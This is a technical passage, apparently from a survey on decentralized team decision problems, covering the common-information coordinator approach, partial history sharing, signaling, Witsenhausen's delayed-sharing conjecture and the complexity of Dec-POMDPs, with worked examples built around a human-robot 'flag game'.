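The prescriptions for a signal of 0 affect only the first term, and those for a signal of 1 affect only the second. Brute force needlessly tries every plan for one case with every plan for the other. The saving grows quickly with the amount of common information. If the public signal had ten possible values, brute force would have to evaluate 16¹⁰ pairs of full rules, about 1.1 trillion, while the coordinator would need only 160 evaluations.

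Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2014), in *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control*, add a second step with a new public signal and new private ones. Each agent remembers its earlier signals, so it can face 16 combinations of signals at the second step. It has 2⁴ possible rules for the first step and 2¹⁶ for the second, so the team has 2⁴⁰ pairs of strategies, again about 1.1 trillion.

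The coordinator works backwards. At the second step, it has to prepare for four combinations of public signals and 16 possible pairs of earlier prescriptions, or 64 cases. Each case has 256 pairs of new prescriptions, so the second step takes 16,384 evaluations, and the first adds 32. (A general formula in the same chapter leaves out the 16 earlier pairs and would give a total of only 1,056, but the chapter's own figure of 2¹⁴ includes them.)

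This is a large reduction, but the number of possible histories still multiplies with every step. For longer problems, the coordinator needs a summary of its history, as a single agent does in a POMDP.

### Partial history sharing

Nayyar and colleagues define a class of many-step problems, called partial history sharing, in which the coordinator has such a summary. At each step, agent i has a current observation yⁱ, which depends on the world state s and some noise, and a local memory mⁱ, which holds some of its own past observations and actions. All agents can also read a shared memory c, which holds some of the team's past observations and actions.

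After acting, each agent copies part of its local information to the shared memory and may keep some or all of the rest in its local memory. If z is everything the agents have just shared, the new shared memory is c together with z, so the shared memory only grows.

Protocols fixed in advance determine what each agent shares and what it keeps private. A protocol might be "share your last action" or "share everything on every tenth step". The agents can't choose to share something extra, even if it seems important, but they can still signal through their actions if the protocol makes those actions visible.

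Several older models differ only in their protocols. Under control sharing, agents see one another's past actions but keep their observations private. Under periodic sharing, they pool everything at regular intervals, and under delayed sharing, after a fixed delay. The protocol can also differ from agent to agent. In an extension of the model, all agents make a common observation at each step, and this also goes into the shared memory.

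The flag game fits this model, with θ as the world state. After the human moves, the protocol adds her action, but not θ, to the shared memory. The robot has no private information when it guesses.

From here on, ℓⁱ stands for agent i's private information, meaning its current observation and local memory together.

### The coordinator's problem is a POMDP

Nayyar and colleagues solve the problem in five stages. In the first, they replace the team with a coordinator and passive agents. At each step, the coordinator reads c, recalls its own earlier prescriptions and chooses a new prescription γⁱ for each agent. Agent i then takes the action γⁱ(ℓⁱ). The world, the observations and the payoffs stay the same.

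The second stage shows that the coordinator faces a POMDP:

| Part of the POMDP | In the coordinator's problem | In the flag game, when the human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | World state and all private information, x = (s, ℓ¹, …, ℓⁿ) | θ |
| Action | One prescription per agent, γ = (γ¹, …, γⁿ) | One of the human's four rules |
| Observation | The newly shared data, z | Work or flag |
| Reward | r(s, γ¹(ℓ¹), …, γⁿ(ℓⁿ)) | 1 if she works, 0 if she flags |

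The hidden state x must include the agents' private information as well as the world state s, because the agents' actions depend on that information. Together, x and γ determine every agent's action. The next world state depends only on s, those actions and fresh noise, and the next observations depend only on the new world state and more fresh noise. The protocols determine which data the agents share and which they keep. So given x and γ, earlier events don't affect the probabilities of what happens next, which is the Markov property that a POMDP requires.

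The property would fail if the shared memory could affect what an agent keeps privately. The hidden state would then have to include the shared memory, which grows at every step.

The coordinator also has perfect recall, since the shared memory loses nothing and the coordinator remembers its own choices. This makes the standard POMDP results available, and the third stage applies them. The coordinator's sufficient statistic is the shared belief

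π(x) = P(x | common information, past prescriptions).

The shared data z follow with certainty from x and γ, so the belief update is simple. The coordinator first discards every x in which the agents, following γ, would have shared something other than z. It then moves the remaining probability forward one step and rescales it:

π′(x′) = Σ P(x′ | x, γ) π(x) / Σ π(x),

with both sums over the values of x that remain. The Bellman equation is

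V_t(π) = max over γ of [ Σ π(x) r(s, γ(ℓ)) + Σ P(z | π, γ) V_{t+1}(π′) ],

where γ(ℓ) is the list of all the agents' actions, the first sum runs over x and the second over z. V is 0 after the last step. For each shared belief, the maximum gives the best prescriptions.

The coordinator's belief only needs to track the world state and the agents' local memories, because the probabilities of their current observations can be computed from that belief and the fixed P(yⁱ | s). As in other POMDPs, the value function for a finite horizon is piecewise linear and convex, so existing POMDP algorithms apply. A discounted version of the equation covers problems that never end, provided the agents' private information doesn't keep growing.

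### How the agents do without a coordinator

No real team has this coordinator, so the fourth stage has to show that its problem and the team's problem are equivalent.

The coordinator can reproduce any joint policy the team could use. Suppose the policy has agent i take the action gⁱ(ℓⁱ, c) at a given step. Once c is known, gⁱ depends only on ℓⁱ, so it is a prescription. Mahajan and Mannan call this partial evaluation and illustrate it with algebra, where setting x = 2 in x² + xy + y² leaves 4 + 2y + y², a function of y alone. The coordinator reads c and issues the resulting prescriptions to the agents.

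The other direction takes more care, because the coordinator's choice can depend on its earlier prescriptions and nobody sends those to the agents. But the agents can work them out. If dₜ is the coordinator's rule at step t, the prescriptions are

γ₁ = d₁(c₁), γ₂ = d₂(c₂, γ₁), γ₃ = d₃(c₃, γ₁, γ₂), and so on.

Nothing disappears from the shared memory, so an agent that can read it at step 3 can also recover what the memory held at steps 1 and 2. The agent can therefore repeat the coordinator's calculation up to the present. It then applies its own part of the current prescription to its private information. It never needs a teammate's private information or a message from anyone.

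To prove that the payoffs match, Nayyar and colleagues fix the initial state of the world and every later draw of noise, then compare the two systems. The first observations are the same in both. The actions are also the same, because either construction makes each agent respond identically to the same information. The next world state and all the memories therefore match, as do the next observations and actions, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The two systems therefore earn the same payoff for every possible set of draws, and so the same payoff on average.

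An optimal strategy for the coordinator then translates into an optimal joint policy for the team, because if some joint policy did better, the coordinator could copy it and do better too.

The fifth stage translates the result back to the agents. Some optimal joint policy has the form

aⁱ = gⁱ(ℓⁱ, π),

so each agent can replace the entire shared memory with the shared belief. Person-by-person reasoning couldn't have shown this. Suppose a teammate's rule depends on whether some irrelevant public number was odd or even. An agent who wants to predict the teammate then has to remember that number as well. The coordinator can drop it from everyone's rule at once.

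Mahajan and Mannan call the coordinator fictitious and say that they could describe the method without it. But the agents do need the same model of the problem and the same coordination strategy, including a common way to break ties.

*Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) has each agent solve the coordinator's problem for itself during play. Each agent estimates the value of different prescriptions by simulating possible futures at random. Separate simulations could give different answers, so all agents start from the same random seed and build identical search trees.

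They tested the program on two defenders of a small computer network, who learn about each other's actions and security alerts one step late. Each defender has two actions and four private memory states, so there are 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 256 pairs of prescriptions. The average cost fell as the number of simulations rose. This is modest evidence, since they tried only one small network and didn't compare the program with other solvers. Their proof that the search converges also assumes an exact shared belief, but the program approximated that belief with 400 samples.

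### Solving the flag game

The coordinator solves the flag game backwards, starting with the robot's guess. Let p be the shared belief that θ = 1 after the human has moved. The robot has no private information, so its prescription is a guess. Guessing 1 earns 10p on average and guessing 0 earns 10(1 − p), so the best guess earns 10 × max(p, 1 − p).

Before the human moves, the shared belief is b. Each of her four rules leads to a different update:

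| Human's prescription | p after work | p after a flag | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | b | Cannot happen | 1 + 10 × max(b, 1 − b) |
| Always flag | Cannot happen | b | 10 × max(b, 1 − b) |
| Flag on 1 | 0 | 1 | (1 − b) + 10 = 11 − b |
| Flag on 0 | 1 | 0 | b + 10 |

Under "flag on 1", for example, the robot can infer θ = 0 from work and θ = 1 from a flag, so it always guesses correctly. The human earns 1 whenever θ = 0, which happens with probability 1 − b.

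Always flagging is worse than always working by exactly 1. When b is below 1/2, always working is worth 11 − 10b, which can't exceed 11 − b. When b is above 1/2, it is worth 1 + 10b, which can't exceed 10 + b. Always working therefore ties for best only when b is 0 or 1 and the robot has nothing to learn. The value of the game is

V(b) = max(11 − b, 10 + b).

The human should flag when θ = 1 if b is below 1/2, and when θ = 0 if b is above 1/2. Each flag lowers the payoff by 1, so she flags the less likely value of θ to flag less often. With b = 0.4 the value is 10.6, which matches the table of sixteen joint policies.

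A player who controlled both moves and could see θ would always get 11. The team's value is lower by the smaller of b and 1 − b, the probability that the human has to raise the flag. The loss is greatest at b = 1/2, where the team's value is 10.5.

To play this solution, the human looks at b, finds her prescription and applies it to θ. The robot looks at the same b and finds the same prescription for her, so it knows how to interpret her action. At b = 1/2 the two codes are equally good, so the players must agree on one beforehand. If she flags when θ = 1 and the robot assumes she flags when θ = 0, every guess is wrong and the average payoff is 0.5.

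Nayyar and colleagues work through a communication problem that resembles a longer, noisier flag game. A sender watches a changing source and transmits one symbol at each step, and a receiver estimates the source's current state. The channel may garble the symbol, but the sender learns what arrived. As in the flag game, the receiver has no private information, so the coordinator prescribes its estimate directly. The sender's prescription maps each source state to a symbol. The solution is equivalent to one Jean Walrand and Pravin Varaiya found in 1983 with methods specific to that problem.

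### Two devices on one channel

Mahajan and Mannan solve a problem in which both agents have private information, unlike the flag game, where only one player does. Two devices send packets over a channel that is sometimes busy, and each can store one packet. A transmission succeeds if the channel is idle and the other device does not transmit. Each success adds 1 to the reward, and every attempt reduces it. Each device observes whether it is holding a packet, but not whether the other is. Both observe all past attempts, and after any attempt both observe whether the channel was busy.

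Mahajan and Mannan begin with person-by-person reasoning. If packets reach the two devices independently, a device can discard what it stored at earlier steps, whatever rule the other device follows. Its private information is then a single bit. A device without a packet can't transmit, so the coordinator has only two prescriptions for each device: "send if you have a packet" and "stay silent". The shared belief reduces to three probabilities: that the first device has a packet, that the second has one, and that the channel is busy.

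They computed optimal strategies for a case in which a packet reaches each device with probability 0.3 per step and the channel keeps its state with probability 0.75. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. If each attempt to send subtracts 0.3 from the reward, the device more likely to hold a packet may send, except that both stay silent for one step after finding the channel busy. With a penalty of 0.4, they stay silent for two steps. With a penalty of 0.2, neither pauses, but the device less likely to hold a packet may send right after a busy signal.

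At each of these costs, the devices never collide, even though neither knows whether the other has a packet, because each can work out from the shared history whose turn it is. The solution depends on the packets arriving independently. Otherwise, old buffer contents might help a device predict its teammate, and its private information could keep growing.

### What the coordinator gains by looking

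Both the coordinator and a planner who sees nothing can find an optimal joint policy, so they reach the same expected payoff. The planner who sees nothing uses open-loop control, choosing full rules that cover every combination of private and common information. The coordinator uses closed-loop control. After observing the common information, it chooses only the part of each rule that applies to that information, which Nayyar and colleagues call a partial control law.

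Suppose the flag game begins with a public light that is red or green with equal probability. The probability that θ = 1 is 0.2 after a red light and 0.8 after a green one. The human's full rule must cover both colors and both values of θ, so she has 16 possible rules. The robot's must cover both colors and both of her possible actions, so it also has 16. A planner who sees nothing searches over pairs of these rules, one for the human and one for the robot.

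The coordinator waits for the light and then compares four prescriptions for the human. Once she has acted, it compares two guesses. It tells her to flag on 1 if the light is red and on 0 if it is green, and the expected payoff is 10.8 for either color. If the players ignored the light and always used the same code, they would average only 10.5. The planner who sees nothing also finds the policy worth 10.8, but every rule it considers has to specify what to do for both colors.

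Because the coordinator observes z, it has to plan for a different belief after each z that could appear, not just for a single next distribution. But each belief covers only what is still uncertain given the common information.

The gain also depends on how often the coordinator chooses partial rules. For teams that pool their information periodically, a 1997 method by James Ooi and colleagues chose all the partial rules up to the next sharing time at once. Nayyar and colleagues choose them one step at a time, which splits the problem into smaller pieces.

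### Everything shared, nothing shared

At one extreme, the agents share all their information. A prescription then has no private information to depend on, so it is just an action. The shared belief covers only the world state, and the coordinator's problem becomes an ordinary POMDP in which one planner chooses everyone's actions.

This case shows most clearly why the planner should see the common information. Suppose everyone sees the same yes-or-no signal at each of 20 steps. The coordinator keeps a probability for each world state, given the signals that have appeared. A planner who sees nothing needs a joint distribution over world states and all 2²⁰ (more than a million) possible signal histories.

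At the other extreme, the agents share nothing. The coordinator then observes nothing, so its belief is unconditional and it can predict exactly how that belief will change. If each agent remembers its full history, this belief is the occupancy state, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the agents have limited memories, the coordinator's problem resembles Sandell's finite-memory problem.

When the team shares no information, the theorem about the form of optimal policies doesn't narrow the choice of rules. The shared belief has only one possible value at each step once the earlier rules are fixed, so a rule based on private information and the shared belief depends only on the private information. The dynamic program still finds the best rules, but the coordinator has no advantage over a planner who sees nothing. Sinha and colleagues note that many teams lack common information, which is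 one reason they settle for a local optimum. The flag game lies between the extremes, since the players share the human's action but not what she knows.

### Why prescriptions don't need to be random

The coordinator could also tell an agent to act at random, for instance to flag with probability 0.3 when θ = 1. In a team problem, this can't raise the best achievable payoff. An agent could make all its random choices before the start, with one draw for every situation it might face, and then follow the resulting deterministic rule. A randomized joint policy is therefore a lottery over deterministic ones, and its expected payoff is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as that average.

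In the flag game with b = 0.4, the two codes are worth 10.6 and 10.4. If the players choose a code by tossing a coin that both can see, they average 10.5. If only the human sees the coin, the robot learns nothing from her action, as before, and the average falls to 6.5.

If there are finitely many actions and possible pieces of private information, the coordinator has finitely many deterministic prescriptions to choose from. In zero-sum games, however, the corresponding planner may need to choose among infinitely many randomized prescriptions, because an opponent can exploit a predictable rule.

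Teams may also need to randomize when they face a limit on some average cost. Suppose the human in the flag game, again with b = 0.4, may raise the flag at most 20% of the time on average. Her only deterministic rule that meets the limit is "always work", with a payoff of 7. If she instead flags half the time when θ = 1 and never when θ = 0, she works with probability 0.8. The robot guesses 1 after a flag and 0 after work, so it is correct with probability 0.8, and the payoff is 0.8 + 8 = 8.8.

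*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) studies teams with limits of this kind. With these limits, the coordinator would have to choose from a continuum of randomized prescriptions, and its equivalent fully observed problem would have uncountably many states. Most of the theory of constrained single-agent problems requires countably many states. Khan and Subramanian therefore prove their main result for the original team problem, without first turning it into a coordinator's problem.

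## The shared belief depends on the rules in force

To update its belief, the coordinator has to know which prescriptions the agents were following. A single agent in a POMDP can compute its belief from its past actions and observations, without knowing the policy that chose those actions. In 1971 Witsenhausen published a claim about teams that overlooked this difference, and nobody refuted the claim until 1978.

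### Why a single agent can ignore its own policy

Suppose an agent sees o₁, takes action a and then sees o₂. Let g(a | o₁) be the probability that its policy picks a after o₁. The probability of this whole sequence, with the state moving from s₁ to s₂, is

P(s₁) P(o₁ | s₁) × g(a | o₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a) P(o₂ | s₂).

To find its belief about s₂, the agent adds up these products over s₁ and rescales. It knows a and o₁, so g(a | o₁) is the same number in every product, and rescaling removes it. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information*, call this the policy-independence property of belief and note that it requires perfect recall. An agent that remembered a but forgot o₁ would need g to infer what it had seen from what it had done.

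A teammate who sees a but not o₁ is in the same position as the forgetful agent. The factor g(a | o₁) varies with o₁, which the teammate doesn't know, so it no longer cancels.

This cancellation lets dynamic programming choose one action at a time for a single agent. As Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011) explain in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, the agent's future beliefs depend on the action it takes now, but not on the actions its rule would have prescribed in other circumstances.

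### One flag, several meanings

With the prescriptions γ written into the likelihood, the coordinator's update is

π′(x′) = Σ P(x′ | x, γ) P(z | x, γ) π(x) / Σ P(z | x, γ) π(x),

where both sums run over x. The likelihood P(z | x, γ) is 0 for every x that the earlier version of the update discards, and 1 for the rest. When z is an action, the prescription is all that connects it to the private information behind it.

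In the flag game, let f₁ be the probability that the human raises the flag when θ = 1, and f₀ the probability that she raises it when θ = 0. After a flag, the shared belief that θ = 1 is

p = b f₁ / [b f₁ + (1 − b) f₀].

This gives the values found earlier for the same flag, with p = 1 under "flag on 1", p = 0 under "flag on 0", and p = b if she always flags. The formula also covers rules she follows imperfectly. If b = 0.4 and she follows "flag on 1" but slips one time in ten, p is about 0.86. If the robot had raised the flag itself, f₁ and f₀ would be equal because the robot can't see θ, so p would equal b under any policy the robot used.

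The human's rule also affects the payoff from her action. Suppose b = 0.6, θ = 0 and the human works. Under "always work", the robot learns nothing and guesses 1, so the payoff is 1. Under "flag on 1", her working reveals that θ = 0, so the robot guesses correctly and the payoff is 11. Her action and θ are the same in both cases, but the payoff differs by 10 because the rules prescribe different actions for θ = 1. The value of working when θ = 0 therefore depends on the rest of the rule, so each step of the coordinator's dynamic program has to compare whole prescriptions.

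Given the prescriptions, the shared belief does not depend on the coordinator's own strategy. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2010), in *A Structural Result for Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, write the next shared belief as F(π, γ¹, γ², z), where F is the same function whatever strategy the coordinator uses. The prescriptions are the coordinator's actions, and it remembers all of them, so how it chose them doesn't affect the belief.

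The agents can compute F too, but only if they know one another's rules. Tavafoghi and colleagues explicitly assume that every agent knows the others' strategies, though not necessarily their actions. An agent uses the past rules to interpret what has happened and the future rules to predict what its teammates will do.

### Signaling

Signaling means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. The flag has no other use.

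Usually an action has other effects as well. In an example that Witsenhausen published in 1968, one controller sees a random starting state exactly but is penalized for moving it. A second controller sees the new state only through noise and tries to bring it to zero, without penalty for the size of its move. If one controller with perfect recall made both moves, rules that are linear in the observations would be optimal. Witsenhausen showed that two controllers can do better with a nonlinear rule. For instance, the first controller can push the state to one of two well-separated values, which the second can usually tell apart despite the noise.

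*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) extends the example to a longer chain of controllers. Each controller after the first gets a noisy reading of the current state and doesn't know what its predecessors saw. Every controller before the last therefore has to both correct the state and shape what the next one will see. Zhu and Başar compute the best performance these controllers can reach with linear rules. In a standard two-stage case, a nonlinear rule with two target values performs better than any linear rule.

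*Optimal Decentralized Control of Coupled Subsystems With Control Sharing* (Mahajan, 2013) shows that signaling, which is known for making team problems harder, can also make them easier. In the paper's model, each controller sees its own local state, a state common to all, and everyone's past actions. The actions affect all the local states, so the local states could look related to someone who hadn't seen the actions, but they are independent given the common states and the actions. Each controller can therefore discard its old local states, and the coordinator can track each current local state separately. With ten controllers and two possible local states each, the coordinator needs 10 probabilities instead of 1,023. The problem of two devices on one channel became simpler for the same reason.

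### Witsenhausen's conjecture about delayed sharing

Witsenhausen's 1971 claim concerned delayed sharing, in which all agents learn one another's observations and actions after n steps. He asserted, without a proof, that the agents could replace their growing common history with

P(state n steps ago | common history).

This summary would be convenient because it doesn't depend on anyone's rules. Everything the agents saw and did up to that earlier step is now common information, so the rules cancel as they do for a single agent.

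In 1978 Varaiya and Walrand proved the claim for a delay of one step and disproved it for longer delays. With a one-step delay, an agent's only private information is its latest observation, which it hasn't yet acted on. That observation depends on the state and sensor noise but not on any rule, so a belief about the state is enough to predict it. With a two-step delay, each agent has also taken an action that its teammates haven't seen.

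### How the counterexample works

Malikopoulos (2021), in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, gives the equations of Varaiya and Walrand's example. Two agents share information after two steps. Chance draws two numbers, v and w, from a joint normal distribution in which each has mean 0 and variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The game then takes three steps:

1. Agent 1 sees v and agent 2 sees w.
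2. Agent 1 sees the sum v + w. Agent 2 picks a number u.
3. The values of v and w become common, but u doesn't. Agent 1 picks a number k.

All other actions are fixed at zero. The team wants to minimize half the expected value of

(v + w − u − k)² + k².

If agent 1 knew u, its best choice would be k = ½(v + w − u). It hasn't seen u, but it knows w, so it can calculate u from agent 2's rule. Suppose v = 1 and w = 2. If the rule is u = 1.5w, then u is 3 and agent 1 should pick k = 0. If the rule is u = w, then u is 2 and it should pick k = ½.

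This calculation would be impossible with Witsenhausen's summary, because the state two steps earlier contains the sum v + w but not w itself, and agent 1's remaining private information is also only that sum.

The loss is easy to work out. Agent 2's best rule is u = 1.5w, its best estimate of v + w. Together with agent 1's best reply, it gives a cost of 0.1875. If agent 1 can use only the sum, the best pair of rules is u = 1.2w and k = 0.2(v + w), and the cost rises to 0.3, which is 60% higher. (Malikopoulos prints u = ½w as the optimum, which would be correct for a covariance of −0.5.)

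In the flag game, the robot sees the human's action and has to infer the private information behind it, whereas agent 1 in this example knows the information and has to infer the action. Both inferences require knowing the teammate's rule. Nayyar and colleagues point out that Witsenhausen's conjecture excluded the second kind of inference, because it implied that agents use their common information only to estimate the old state, not to work out what the others have done since.

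Static team theory covers teams whose actions don't affect what anyone observes. According to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025), it has been useful for one-step delays, but extending it to arbitrary delays is still difficult, largely because of Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample.

### Summaries that keep track of the rules

The summary Kurtaran proposed in 1979 for longer delays is a joint distribution over the state n steps ago and all the actions taken since. This distribution does depend on the rules. He proved that it was sufficient at the final step but gave only a brief argument for earlier steps.

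Nayyar and colleagues consider Kurtaran's proof incomplete. It requires a way to compute the next distribution using only the current one and the newly shared data, but the updates they tried to derive also needed other information. They could neither repair the proof nor find a counterexample, so they left open whether his result is true.

They proved instead that two other summaries are sufficient. One is the coordinator's shared belief, which depends on all the past rules. The other has two parts:

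- Witsenhausen's belief about the state n steps ago, which doesn't depend on the rules.
- The agents' prescriptions from the last n − 1 steps, with any inputs that have since become common filled in.

In Varaiya and Walrand's example, agent 2's prescription at step 2 maps w to u. By step 3 w is common information, and filling it in reduces the prescription to the number u. Agent 1 then has both v + w and u, which is all it needs to choose k.

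The two-part summary also shows that the current belief depends directly on the rules of the last n − 1 steps, while older rules matter only through the observations and actions they led to. After n steps, both the information an agent acted on and the action it took are common, so nobody needs the rule to infer one from the other. Nayyar and colleagues call this delayed separation. When n is 1, the summary has no recent prescriptions to keep and reduces to Witsenhausen's. In the flag game, θ never becomes common, so the human's rule would keep affecting the shared belief even if the game had many more steps.

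The same pattern appears when agents may use only linear rules. *Sufficient statistics for linear control strategies in decentralized systems* (2014) combines a rule-independent estimate of the delayed state with a window of recent prescriptions, which depends on the rules.

### When the rules don't matter

In some settings, the shared belief is the same whatever rules the agents have followed. The coordinator can then update it from π and z alone. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, identify several such settings for two agents:

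- Both agents share all their observations and actions after one step. By the time a teammate sees an action, it also sees the observation behind it. The result also holds if one agent shares its observations immediately.
- Only agent 1's actions affect the state, and it shares its observations immediately or after one step. Agent 2's observations can take longer to become common. Agent 2 may act on them in the meantime, but its actions don't change the state and aren't part of the common information.
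- Each agent has a local state, and both see a global state and all past actions. The next local states depend on the global state and the actions, but not on the current local states. An action may reveal an agent's local state, but that information is out of date by the next step.

The flag game would fit these conditions if the robot learned θ as soon as the human acted, or if a new, independent θ were drawn before the robot guessed. Either change would also remove the human's only reason to raise the flag.

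The coordinator still has to choose prescriptions in these settings, because the agents have private information when they act. But the agents no longer need to remember past rules to update their belief.

Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues need this property because they study players whose interests may conflict. Such players can't rely on one another to follow a rule, and backward induction would generally fail if their beliefs depended on past rules. A team doesn't need the property because the coordinator chooses the rules and remembers them. However, the coordinator's belief is correct only if the agents follow those rules.

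## What the exact reduction costs

The coordinator turns a team problem into an ordinary POMDP, but that POMDP is often enormous because its actions are prescriptions. If an agent has |A| actions and |P| possible values of its private information, it has |A|^|P| prescriptions, because a prescription can assign any action to each value. In the flag game, the human has only 2² = 4 prescriptions, and the robot has only 2¹ = 2 because its private information has one possible value.

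Garrido-Merchán shows how quickly the numbers grow:

| Agents | Private information states per agent | Actions per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Combinations for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | About 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

These are the coordinator's options at a single step. A computer evaluating a billion combinations per second would need more than three days to go through the last row once, for one shared belief. The belief stays fairly small in that example, with 8³ = 512 probabilities for each world state. Most of the growth is in the number of rules to compare.

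Private information also tends to accumulate. An agent with two actions and two possible observations per step has 4 possible action-observation histories after one step, 64 after three and more than a million after ten. A policy assigns an action to every history, so the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories, which itself grows exponentially with the number of steps. By Garrido-Merchán's count, a single agent of this kind has about 2.1 million deterministic policies for 3 steps. The number of policies has 103 digits for 5 steps and more than 105,000 digits for 10. He concludes that coordinator methods are practical when private information is small, which usually means the problem was designed to make most observations public.

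### Why no cheap reduction exists

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, gave strong evidence that no reduction can avoid these numbers in general. They studied the problem of deciding whether some joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP has an expected total reward of at least a given target over a given number of steps. For two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete if there are fewer steps than world states, and at least as hard without that limit.

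NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, which grows like 2 raised to some power of the input's length. The proof may be exponentially long, and finding it may be much harder than checking it. For a Dec-POMDP, the proof is a joint policy that reaches the target. "Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any in the class, because every other NEXP problem can be translated efficiently into a Dec-POMDP.

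Some NEXP problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Dec-POMDPs have none either. Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If they are right, even exponential time isn't enough for the hardest Dec-POMDPs.

The proof starts from the puzzle of deciding whether tiles of certain types can cover an n × n grid, with a required type in the top left corner and all neighboring tiles compatible. The input gives n in binary, so eleven digits are enough to describe a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, which takes over a million tiles to cover.

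The original conference paper, which dates from 2000 and is available as Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) under the same title, turns this puzzle into a game for two agents:

1. Chance picks two squares, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 sees only the first square's position and agent 2 only the second's.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its square.
3. The team scores 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match. If the second square is directly to the right of the first or directly below it, the tiles must be compatible. If the first square is the top left corner, its tile must be of the required type.

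An agent doesn't know which square its teammate has, so its answer has to fit whichever one that is. Its policy assigns a tile to every square, which makes it a complete tiling. Both agents must use the same tiling, because they sometimes get the same square. The team can expect a score of 0 only if the puzzle has a solution.

The game is much smaller than the grid. For n = 1,024, it takes 40 steps to pick the squares, and the world state records only how the two positions are related. A single agent that saw both squares could easily choose two tiles that fit there. But the team's coordinator sees neither square, so each prescription for the final step must assign a tile to every square in the grid. With three tile types, each agent has 3^1,048,576 possible prescriptions for that step, a number with about half a million digits.

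The later journal version by Bernstein and colleagues proves that the problem is just as hard for two agents whose combined observations always reveal the world state. Splitting that information between the agents is therefore enough to make the problem this hard.

The corresponding yes-or-no problem for a single-agent POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not quickly. If an efficient method could turn every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP that was only polynomially larger, a polynomial amount of memory would also be enough for Dec-POMDPs, and therefore for every problem in NEXP. As Garrido-Merchán points out, PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would then all be the same class. Nobody has ruled this out, but most complexity theorists believe otherwise.

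The coordinator is consistent with this result because its POMDP can be exponentially larger than the team's problem. Bernstein and colleagues hoped in 2000 that their theorem would lead researchers to give up on easy reductions to centralized problems and try completely different approaches. They were right to discourage easy reductions, but their call for completely different approaches now looks too pessimistic, since the occupancy-state solvers described earlier do reduce the team's problem to a single planner's.

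NEXP-completeness describes the worst case, and some team problems are easier, such as those in which the agents share all their information. Garrido-Merchán also cites a 2004 result by Becker and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but far below NEXP, when each agent sees its own local state and the agents affect one another only through the shared reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also allows an exponential reduction in complexity.

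Sinha and colleagues note that finding even a nearly optimal policy is hard in general, as Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003. Faster methods therefore have to make further assumptions about the problem or give up the guarantee of a near-optimal result.

### Approximate summaries

An agent can safely forget details that don't help to predict rewards or teammates. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error when a summary of private information is only approximately sufficient. Each agent replaces its private information with a short list of numbers, and the coordinator keeps a belief over the world state and these lists. The summary has to meet two conditions:

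- For any joint action, the reward it predicts differs from the exact prediction by at most ε.
- Its prediction of the coordinator's next belief differs from the exact one by at most δ. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Let L be the most that the value can change per unit of change in the belief. With T steps in total, the error in the value at step t is then at most

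(T − t + 1)(ε + Lδ).

The proof works backwards from the end, where the value is 0 and there is no error. Each earlier step adds at most ε from its own reward and Lδ from the change in the next belief. If ε is 0.01 and Lδ is 0.02, the value of a ten-step problem is off by at most 0.3.

This bound is of limited help because the theorem requires a separate summary for each distinct piece of private information. The summaries can be shorter, but there can't be fewer of them, so |P|, the exponent in the number of prescriptions, stays the same. Merging histories into one summary would lower |P|, but the theorem doesn't cover that. The two conditions must also hold for every possible history, however unlikely.

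Common information needs compressing too, since the shared memory keeps growing. *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compresses both common and private information into summaries. Khan and Subramanian adapt the idea to teams with limits on their average costs. A learning algorithm for such a team gives each limit a penalty weight and keeps adjusting the weights. Khan and Subramanian's summaries work for any weights, so the team doesn't have to learn new summaries after each adjustment.

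### Quasi-polynomial planning

In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) prove bounds on running time as well as on error. Their algorithms take quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. A typical example is n raised to the power log₂ n, which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a billion for n³ and about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. This is a major theoretical improvement over exponential time, but such algorithms can still be far too slow to use.

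The result assumes that the agents share enough information, for example by pooling everything after a fixed delay. It also assumes observability, which roughly means that different beliefs about the world state lead to noticeably different predictions of what the agents will see. This assumption fails if every state produces the same observations. Liu and Zhang also prove hardness results showing that neither assumption is enough on its own.

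Even under these assumptions, planning with the full common history is inefficient, so Liu and Zhang keep only a recent window of it. Observability makes this reasonable because old observations gradually lose their influence on the belief as new ones arrive. They require the window to be accurate only on average over the histories that occur, whereas Mao and colleagues require accuracy for every history. Liu and Zhang call this weaker requirement the key to their running times.

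Liu and Zhang's main algorithms search for an equilibrium, which for a team may be only a person-by-person optimum, like the pair worth 7 in the flag game. Finding the best joint policy is harder, and they achieve quasi-polynomial time only under further assumptions about the problem's structure.

### When agents choose what to share

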